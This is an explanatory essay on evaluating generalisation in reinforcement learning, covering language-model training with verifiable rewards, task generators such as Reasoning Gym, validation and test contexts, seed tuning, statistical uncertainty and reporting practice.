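A language model solving a written puzzle seldom has to infer much context, because the prompt usually states it. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes an answer, and a program checks it and assigns the reward. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of one).

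Many studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by

(R − mean) / standard deviation,

where R is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If three of eight answers are right and a right answer earns 1, each right answer scores +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

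A *task generator* produces the prompts and supplies the checker. Its settings, such as the number of variables or the size of a grid, act as context features. Researchers can set each one separately, which they can't do with the contents of a level seed. When the model answers in one turn, the settings change the starting state, which is the prompt, and which answers earn a reward. The dynamics stay the same in every context because each transition only appends the chosen token, whereas changing the pole length in a cart-pole task changes the dynamics.

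### One generator, three tests

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, published more than 100 task generators with answer checkers. One of them, knights_knaves, produces puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie. In the paper's example, Zoey says that Riley is a liar, and Riley says that at least one of the two tells the truth. The solution is that Zoey lies and Riley tells the truth.

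The generator's three main settings, each 2 by default, control the number of people, how deeply a statement can nest one claim inside another, and how many claims an "and" or "or" can join. The generator also varies the names and the words for the two types of people. Each puzzle comes with a record of its settings, statements and solution, so the ground-truth context is available.

The default settings would make a poor in-range test. Two people have four possible combinations of types, and a statement is true or false in each, which allows 2⁴ = 16 logically different statements and 256 pairs of them. Only 108 of those pairs have exactly one solution, so thousands of training puzzles, and the test puzzles too, would repeat the same few problems in different words. Only the wording could be unique to each puzzle, although Stojanovski and colleagues argue that generators remove the worry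 about memorisation because no two instances are identical. With three people, up to about 17 million combinations of statements are possible.

A better design starts with three people. The nesting limits below are illustrative, and the third setting stays at 2.

| Set | People | Nesting limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Training | 4 | 2 |
| In-range test | new puzzles from the three training pairs | |
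| Unseen-combination test | 4 | 3 |
| Harder-than-training test | 5 | 2 |
| Harder-than-training test | 3 | 4 |

The nesting setting is only an upper limit. In the example, the limit was 2, but Zoey's statement contains no nesting. Some puzzles generated for the unseen combination would therefore be simple enough to belong to the training set, and researchers would have to use the recorded statements to remove them. They should also allow for guessing, which succeeds one time in eight with three people and one time in 32 with five.

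### What transferred in Reasoning Gym

The published experiments tested transfer between tasks rather than between settings of the same task. Stojanovski and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on several generators from one category, then tested it on a held-out generator from the same category.

| Category | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
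|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 |

Each evaluation set had 50 problems, so one problem is worth 2 points, which is the whole gain in cognition.

Transfer between categories was often larger. Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 reported pairings. Training on algorithms raised algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra to 45.6%, which is odd because the model learned little about games. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that games teach the model to satisfy constraints. The model may also have learned to format its answers correctly. The accuracy scores exclude the separate format reward, but a checker that can't find the answer will probably still mark it wrong. Training a model with the format reward alone would show how much of the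 gain comes from formatting.

Training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry also raised the Qwen model's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. A Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1 points. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured 62.2% for the same Qwen model with no extra training. The two evaluations may have used different prompts, answer checking or problems, and such choices evidently affect the score as much as the training did.

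### The oracle performance gap

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a standard split into training and test problems still says anything about generalisation. They trained one model on the training problems and an "oracle" on the test problems themselves, then scored both on the test problems. The *oracle performance gap* is

OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle,

where P is accuracy on the test set. They calculated it for reinforcement learning and for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions. The table shows percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. DeepScaler is another collection of mathematics problems, GSM8K contains school word problems, and HeadQA comes from Spanish medical exams.

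| Benchmark | Untrained | RL on training set | RL on test set | Gap, RL | Gap, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 | 34.58 |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 4.66 |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 | 36.04 |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 | 32.01 |

The 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results, with gaps between −0.77% and 1.07% for reinforcement learning and between 4.75% and 25% for supervised fine-tuning. The gap for reinforcement learning stayed below 2% with another algorithm, another model family and three more benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test problems are probably so alike that testing on unseen problems is no longer informative.

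That is one possible reading, and it would make these benchmarks ordinary in-distribution tests. Procgen agents also closed the performance gap between training levels and new ones once they had trained on enough levels.

The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is weaker evidence than it looks. In all eight comparisons, the model fine-tuned on the training set scored below the untrained model. On MATH, this fine-tuning lowered the larger model's score from 68.8% to 42.0%. The oracle fine-tuned on the test set reached only 64.2%, which makes it a poor upper limit because the untrained model scored higher. The HeadQA scores for the two supervised oracles are identical to the untrained scores, 54.96 and 52.24, which suggests a copying error.

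Another explanation is that the base model already had most of the skills, and training mainly taught it to use them reliably. For the larger model, a tenth of the training data produced about 90% of the full gain on both MATH and HeadQA, but only 11% on GSM8K, so this explanation can't account for all of the gains. Chen and colleagues reject data leakage because training raised the model's scores. The improvement shows that the model couldn't already answer everything, but not how much of the material it had seen before.

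Reinforcement learning may also make poor use of the test set, in which case a gap near zero reflects the training method as well as the benchmark. The reward indicates whether the model's answer was right but not what the correct answer is, so training on a problem the model can't solve may not help. The larger oracle still failed a quarter of the MATH problems it had trained on.

### What pretraining has already covered

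Splitting a task generator's settings into training and test sets controls only the data a language model is trained on during reinforcement learning. Its pretraining text may well include held-out contexts, such as liar puzzles with five people. A simulated cart-pole agent normally starts with random weights, so it has no experience outside its training contexts.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also controlled pretraining by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on generated word problems. The context features were the number of arithmetic operations and the setting of the story, such as a zoo or a school.

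In one experiment, pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in story setting A, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in setting B. The researchers varied the share of B problems in pretraining, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, half on A and half on B, so any difference between the models came from pretraining. Models pretrained with no B problems, or only 0.1%, failed to master B. Models pretrained with 1% could solve B problems with up to 20 operations at least once in 128 attempts.

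In another experiment, pretraining stopped at problems with 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results at those lengths and also at 15 to 20. The generator's settings show that the problems with 15 to 20 operations were longer than any in either stage of training. Nobody outside the developer can check this for a model like Qwen2.5. Researchers can at least run such a model on every test set before reinforcement learning and report the scores, so that readers can see what the training added.

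### Three stress tests

Chen and colleagues propose testing models by difficulty, by distance from the training problems and with altered premises.

To test the effect of difficulty, the researchers had another language model sort MATH problems into five levels, then trained a separate model on each. The larger model scored 64.0% on level-5 problems after training on level 5 and 52.0% after training on level 1, but the level-5 model had trained on the same problems it was tested on. In a related experiment with separate test problems, level-5 training led level-1 training by 52.5% to 50.0%. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems per level, so this lead is a single problem. The smaller model's lead, 47.5% to 32.5%, is better evidence that harder training problems help, although the researchers had chosen which version of each model to keep by its score on the same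 test.

The distance test used a numerical measure of how similar two problems are in meaning. After training on 2,000 closely related problems, the larger model gained 7.25 points on the nearest fifth of the remaining problems and lost 2.5 on the farthest fifth. The smaller model's gains also shrank with distance. The decline is steady, but each test set has only 80 problems, so the losses at the far end amount to two or three problems. The measure also combines topic, wording and difficulty, which a generator could vary separately.

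The altered-premise test resembles the reversed controls of the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, except that the prompt states the reversal. One problem defines speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that covers 120 km in two hours. The correct answer under this rule is 1/60, but the model answered 60. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three reviewers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

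A model may therefore fail to act on the context even when the prompt states it. The paper gives no scores for the untrained models on the altered problems, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning made this failure more or less common.

### Changing the settings between training and test

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, came closest to the three-test design. Their generator produces tasks in which the model sees the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another and must find inputs that produce a given output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks with outputs of four to six digits and two inputs to find. Accuracy was about 90% on new functions at the same settings and stayed above 80% when the model had to find three to six inputs. It fell to 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differed in length, which were absent from training.

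The model's method also changed. At the training settings, it worked backwards through the function in 85% of its answers. That share fell below half when the outputs were longer, with or without extra inputs to find, and when the lengths differed. In the other answers, it guessed whole strings, often until it ran out of space. Guessing might just work for four digits, which allow 10,000 strings, but it is much less likely to work for ten, which allow 10 billion.

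Replacing half of the training tasks with functions that have only one valid input nearly doubled the use of working backwards and greatly improved accuracy on the hardest tests. The replacement tasks resemble the tests less than the tasks they replaced, because every test asks for several inputs. As with cart-pole, the distance between training and test settings was a poor predictor of transfer.

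Other studies find that some changes of setting are much harder than others. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems below a complexity limit and found notable gains on problems above it. Gains were limited when a test combined skills that the model had practised separately, such as finding common factors of integers and finding the roots of polynomials. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on simpler tasks helped with more complex ones, but that transfer to a different representation of the same procedure was almost zero or negative. Such a change would probably count as stylistic in Reasoning Gym, whose designers define stylistic settings as ones that don't affect difficulty.

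### Hard for the generator, hard for the model

A "hard" label or a larger number in the settings doesn't always mean a harder problem. Reasoning Gym's "hard" configuration for a small Sudoku leaves 6 to 10 cells blank, while the "easy" one leaves 8 to 12. For one palindrome task, the two configurations are identical. Reasoning Gym's shortest-path generator lets researchers raise the share of blocked cells. If it blocks cells independently and 60% of a large grid is blocked, there will hardly ever be a path, so a model that always answers "infeasible" will be right almost every time.

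Difficulty also depends on what the prompt supplies. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, generated questions about networks of causes and effects. Questions about the effect of an intervention are usually ranked as harder than questions about what an observation implies. They were easier here because the prompt gave every probability, so interventions required less calculation. On kinds of question absent from training, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning only for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

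Researchers can measure difficulty directly instead of relying on the settings. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) sorted tasks by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them before training. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, training on the easy tasks raised that model's score on the hard ones by 60.1 points. A gain that large suggests many of the "hard" tasks were hard mainly because the model hadn't yet learned to use the shop. Sorting by success rate also ties the split to one model, so a stronger model would need a new split.

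## Tuning, sampling and reporting

Chen and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored best on the final test. On every contextual benchmark, researchers similarly have to set *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, and pick a *checkpoint* (a copy of the policy saved during training), and they often revise a method's design several times. If they make these choices using scores in the test contexts, the final score will probably be too high, even though the policy never trained in those contexts.

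Suppose 50 settings all have a true average return of 400, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 50 scores will average about 422. The extra 22 points are luck and would disappear in new contexts.

To avoid this, researchers need three sets of contexts. They train the policy in the training contexts, choose settings and checkpoints using the *validation contexts*, and measure the result in test contexts that they did not use for any choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tuning on the final test scenarios as a common evaluation failure.

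Procgen's usual protocol has only training and test levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which introduced the replay method that Garcin and colleagues later studied, compared hyperparameter settings on Procgen by their average test return. Separate validation levels would have been easy to add, because the generator can produce as many as needed. For example, researchers could tune on levels 200 to 1,199 and test on levels from 1,200 onwards.

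### What validation contexts can select for

Validation contexts drawn from the training ranges can show that a setting memorises its training contexts, or that a checkpoint was saved after overfitting set in, but not which setting extrapolates best. If setting A averages 480 points inside the ranges and 300 outside, while setting B averages 475 and 400, in-range validation selects A. In-range scores may also be too close to be useful. In both Dreamer studies, nearly all the agents trained on varied contexts did well inside the ranges, so small random differences could have decided the choice.

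Researchers who care about extrapolation can validate outside the training range and test further out. If they train on pole lengths of 0.4–0.6, they might validate on 0.3–0.4 and 0.6–0.7, then test on lengths below 0.3 and above 0.7. They should report doing so, because a method tuned this way has an advantage over one tuned only inside the training range. Benad and colleagues used the out-of-range test contexts themselves to choose how to mask and rescale their encoder's inputs, which left no untouched set for the final measurement.

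Validation also needs enough environments and seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which researchers tune an algorithm on some of six environments and then evaluate it on all six. Conclusions varied noticeably more between experiments when researchers tuned on two environments rather than three. They varied even more when each setting had three training seeds instead of 100.

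### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Training seeds can cause the same problem as test contexts. The seed determines a network's initial weights and many of the agent's random choices, so a hyperparameter setting may do well with one seed and badly with another. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how well tuned settings carry over to new seeds. The table gives their results for PPO on Acrobot, where the score is roughly the number of steps the agent needs to swing up, so lower is better. Random search tries settings at random, while DEHB, an evolutionary method, tries many settings in short runs and continues the best.

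| Seeds used for tuning | Random search: tuning seeds | Random search: new seeds | DEHB: tuning seeds | DEHB: new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

In the first three rows, DEHB looked like the better search method on the tuning seeds, but the settings it found were far worse on new seeds. Comparing one method's tuning scores with another's test scores would therefore be badly misleading.

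Luck alone is unlikely to explain DEHB's results. Acrobot episodes normally stop at 500 steps, so if a successful run scores about 80 and a failed one 500, an average of 465 means that about 8% of runs succeed. The chance that all five tuning seeds would succeed is then about four in a million, so something else probably differed between the tuning and test runs. The random search results more plausibly reflect ordinary overfitting to seeds, since the gap is large after tuning on one seed and small after tuning on three.

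Tuning on more seeds did not reliably help. On Pendulum, with a different algorithm, settings found by random search scored 168, 159, 398 and 150 on new seeds after tuning on one, three, five and ten seeds, respectively (lower is better). Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder.

They recommend that researchers publish their tuning and evaluation seeds and keep the two lists separate. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates them by adding 100,000 to every tuning seed, so that none matches an evaluation seed. New training seeds don't replace new contexts, because a setting can work on every seed and still suit only the pole lengths on which researchers tuned it.

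### An example with explicit validation contexts

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes validation contexts part of the learning method. Agents train in a single context, with the standard physics of a simulated robot. An outer search adjusts the reward so that the resulting policy does well in 25 validation contexts, where two features, such as torso mass and floor friction, range from 0.1 to 3 times their defaults. The search uses only the average return from these contexts, not the states or actions, so the method could suit a company whose clients will share a score but not their data.

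In each of up to 100 rounds, the search tries 60 versions of the reward, briefly trains a policy with each, and passes the policy with the best validation score to the next round. It can compare up to 6,000 policies on the same 25 contexts, so the winning validation score is not a fair estimate of performance. Usaratniwart and colleagues therefore tested the final policies in 100 new contexts from the same ranges.

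| Task | PPO, one context | Reward search | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

The domain-randomisation agents trained directly in the 25 validation contexts as well as the standard one. The reward search had much less access to the validation contexts, but it came close to or outperformed these agents on three of the four tasks.

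These averages come from five training runs per method, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for eight comparisons. That was too few runs for any difference to reach significance, because the corrected threshold was a p-value of 0.00625 and the smallest p-value the rank test could give was 2/252, or about 0.0079, even if every run of one method beat every run of the other. With six runs per method, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.0022. The lack of significance is therefore no evidence that the methods perform equally well.

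Usaratniwart and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain comes from the changed rewards and how much from choosing the best of many policies. They propose repeating the search with the original reward throughout. If the gain remained, selection on the validation contexts would be enough to explain it.

### Seeds, contexts and episodes

A clean test set still gives an uncertain score. Suppose an agent's return varies with a standard deviation of 20 points between training seeds, 30 between contexts and 40 between episodes in the same context. Suppose also that there is no interaction, so a policy from a good seed is better by the same amount in every context. With S seeds, C contexts and E episodes for each pairing of the two, the standard error of the average is

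√(20²/S + 30²/C + 40²/(S × C × E)).

With 5 seeds, 20 contexts and 10 episodes, the three terms are 80, 45 and 1.6, which gives a standard error of 11.3. The table shows how the standard error would change with more seeds, contexts or episodes.

| Seeds | Contexts | Episodes per seed and context | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 9.6 |
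| 20 | 20 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 5.6 |

Results vary most between individual episodes, but the first design already averages over 1,000 of them, so running ten times as many makes almost no difference. Adding seeds helps most here, but it also takes the most compute because each seed requires a new training run.

Treating the 1,000 episodes as independent would give a standard error of 1.7, which is too small by a factor of nearly seven because the episodes come from only five policies and 20 contexts.

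The calculation also depends on whether the test contexts are the full set of interest or a sample from it. If a city wants to know how a controller performs at its own 282 intersections, and the test includes all of them, the choice of intersections adds no sampling error, so the middle term drops out. In the example, this reduces the standard error to 9.0 with 5 seeds and 4.5 with 20. If 20 pole lengths are used to represent every length between 0.3 and 0.85, they are a sample, and the term has to stay.

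Seeds and contexts usually interact. For example, one training run may produce a policy that handles long poles well, while another produces one that is better with short poles. This interaction adds a variance term, divided by S × C. The training contexts can also be a sample. If every run trains on the same 20 contexts, adding seeds won't show how much the result depends on that selection.

Comparing two methods in the same test contexts reduces the uncertainty in their difference, because a hard context lowers both scores. With 5 seeds each and no interaction between method and context, the standard error of the difference is 12.8, compared with 15.9 if each method had its own contexts. Variation between seeds still adds uncertainty, as does any tendency for one method to do relatively better in particular contexts.

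*TANDEM* (2026), a study of cooperating agents, keeps separate pools of level seeds for training, validation and testing, and compares methods on the same 100 unseen episodes. Because it trains only one policy per method, its statistical test can show that one of these policies is better than another on new levels, but not that the method would usually produce a better policy. The paper acknowledges this limit.

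*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, makes a similar distinction. A single seed may be enough to measure a property of one trained system if the measurement varies little within the trial, but it is not enough to claim that a change in training improved the result.

Smaller differences between methods take many more seeds to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about 15.7 × (σ/d)² seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 20 and both methods tested in the same contexts, detecting a difference of 20 points takes 16 seeds per method, 10 points takes 63, and 5 points takes about 250. *Position* (2024) argues that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and environment. As an alternative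 to ranking algorithms, it recommends experiments that explain how an algorithm behaves.

### What an interquartile mean leaves out

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for summaries that work with only a handful of runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Median scores varied so much between subsets that a dependable comparison needed 50 to 100 runs.

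They recommend the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the scores pooled across all runs and tasks. A few extreme scores affect it less than they affect an ordinary mean, and it is less uncertain than a median.

To show the remaining uncertainty, Agarwal and colleagues use a *stratified bootstrap*. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, with repeats allowed. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the new collection, and does all this thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these means is the confidence interval. In their Atari tests, these intervals were reliable with ten runs but too narrow with three.

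This procedure assumes that each task has its own training runs. In a contextual benchmark, one trained policy usually provides the scores for every context, so a bad seed lowers them all. If a program resamples seeds separately for each context, it mixes good and bad seeds, and their effects appear to cancel. In the example with 5 seeds and a fixed list of 20 contexts, the calculated standard error for an ordinary mean would be about 2.4 instead of 9.0. The program should resample whole seeds, keeping each policy's scores together, and also resample the contexts if they represent a wider population.

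An interquartile mean can also hide failure in the worst contexts. Here are two invented agents, each tested in eight contexts:

| Agent | Scores in the eight contexts | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 10, 75, 80, 80, 85, 90, 90 | 63.75 | 80 |
| Y | 68, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80, 82 | 75 | 75 |

X ranks first by the interquartile mean even though it fails almost completely in a quarter of the contexts. A confidence interval around its average of 80 wouldn't reveal those failures, because it describes the uncertainty of that average, not the spread of the scores.

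*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* first averages each policy's returns over 20 contexts on the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which avoids resampling contexts as if they were separate runs. But averaging lets high returns in some contexts offset low returns in others. With 14 tasks and ten seeds, the interquartile mean then leaves out the lowest 35 of 140 averages, so it would be the same whether those 35 were slightly below the rest or all zero.

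Agarwal and colleagues also recommend *performance profiles*, which show the share of scores above each threshold. At a threshold of 50, X's profile would be at 75% and Y's at 100%, which makes X's failures visible. Averaging the worst tenth of contexts would also help reveal such failures.

### How normalisation changes the winner

Returns from different tasks or contexts need a common scale before averaging because, as Whiteson and colleagues warned, reward scales can reverse a ranking:

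| | Context 1 (maximum 100) | Context 2 (maximum 1,000) | Average return | Average share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 500 | 300 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 50 | 600 | 325 | 0.55 |

B wins on raw returns because the second context has larger rewards, and A wins once both contexts count equally.

Dividing by another agent's score can be worse. Many Procgen papers divided by PPO's return, which is very low in some games. If PPO scores 2 out of 100 in one game and a new method scores 6, the normalised score is 3, which looks like a huge advance although the method gained only 4 points. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few such games dominated the averages, and recommended using Procgen's fixed minimum and maximum scores instead. They then estimated how likely each method was to beat the method it was said to improve on in a randomly chosen game. Several of the claimed improvements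 were only 50–70% likely, and one was 40–50% likely.

### Maps of individual contexts

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, advises researchers to rely less on combined scores and analyse each game separately, because every average loses information. He found that the ranking of two well-known algorithms changed depending on which Atari games he included, even when he used interquartile means and confidence intervals.

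McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, illustrate the same point with only two contexts. They trained agents to defend a simulated computer network, where a perfect defence scores zero. One attacker heads straight for the critical server, while the other tries to take over the whole network on the way.

| Trained against | Direct attacker | Roaming attacker | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
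| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Roaming attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The first and last agents score almost the same on the mix but suit different uses. The first is excellent against one attacker and very poor against the other, while the last is mediocre against both.

Researchers can plot the average return at each point on a grid when context features are numerical. Benjamins and colleagues consider this a main advantage of explicit contexts, because it shows how far from the training range performance starts to fall. Usaratniwart and colleagues plotted returns for 225 combinations of two features, with values up to 4.5 times the defaults. On most tasks, their policies kept high returns with one feature above the validated range but did much worse with both above it. Their main test score could not have measured this, because all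 100 test contexts lay within that range.

A map is noisier than an average. In the example with 5 seeds and 10 episodes, each point has a standard error of 10.6, so some of the 225 points will look unusually bad by chance. Researchers should check a suspicious region with new training runs. As with the optimality gap, they need the best possible return at each point. Since a map shows only two features, a benchmark with ten features needs 45 maps to cover every pair. These maps can still miss failures that depend on three features together.

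### Unequal comparisons

A difference between two scores may come from something other than the method under test. For example, a context-aware agent has a larger input, which adds parameters to its network. To test whether knowing the context helps, researchers should give the blind agent a network with about the same number of parameters and the same amount of training. They should compare an agent that has memory with another agent that has memory. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends that researchers state any additional information an agent used in training or testing.

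McFadden and colleagues recommend including an agent that acts at random. They used one in a task where agents alter a record of a malicious program's behaviour so that a detector no longer recognises it. Random actions already worked well, so most of the success came from the actions the designers had made available, not from learning. Agents with access to the detector's internal state did not necessarily do better than those without it.

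Compared methods also often get different numbers of training steps. After 30 million steps of ordinary training, the reward search by Usaratniwart and colleagues could use another 100 × 60 × 81,920 steps, or about 490 million. The PPO agents had only the first 30 million, and the domain-randomisation agents had 50 million. Both had stopped improving by then, so training them for longer might not have changed the result. But unlike the other two methods, the search could also choose among thousands of policies.

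Tuning IDAAC, a method for Procgen, originally took 810 training runs. Eimer and colleagues later tuned it automatically on three of the games, and the tuner DEHB ranked slightly ahead of the original settings with a budget of only 16 runs. Uneven tuning can therefore decide a comparison, as it may have done for Packer and colleagues. Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same tuning budget and an equally wide choice of settings.

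### What papers report

Readers can check for these errors only if papers describe the experiment fully, and many do not. McFadden and colleagues examined 66 papers, published between 2018 and 2025, that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. In 38 (57.6%), they found neither repeated training runs nor an analysis of variation between runs, and only 22 covered both properly. A complete list of hyperparameters appeared in 21 papers, and another 21 gave none. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) examined 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence of repeated training in ten: one of the 15 on reasoning, and nine of the 27 on agents that take several steps or work together.

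Neither group of papers is a sample of work on contextual benchmarks, where training runs often use much less compute, so the percentages may not apply there. McFadden and colleagues looked for 11 kinds of error, but not for missing context ranges or missing validation sets, so their audit doesn't measure how common those two omissions are.

Agarwal and colleagues published the scores of all their individual runs and urged others to do the same. For a contextual benchmark, the equivalent is a file that lists each episode's training seed, ground-truth context, context set and return. From this file, readers could recalculate the averages with different weights, find the worst contexts and check which ranges the test covered. They would still need a separate explanation of how the researchers chose the settings.
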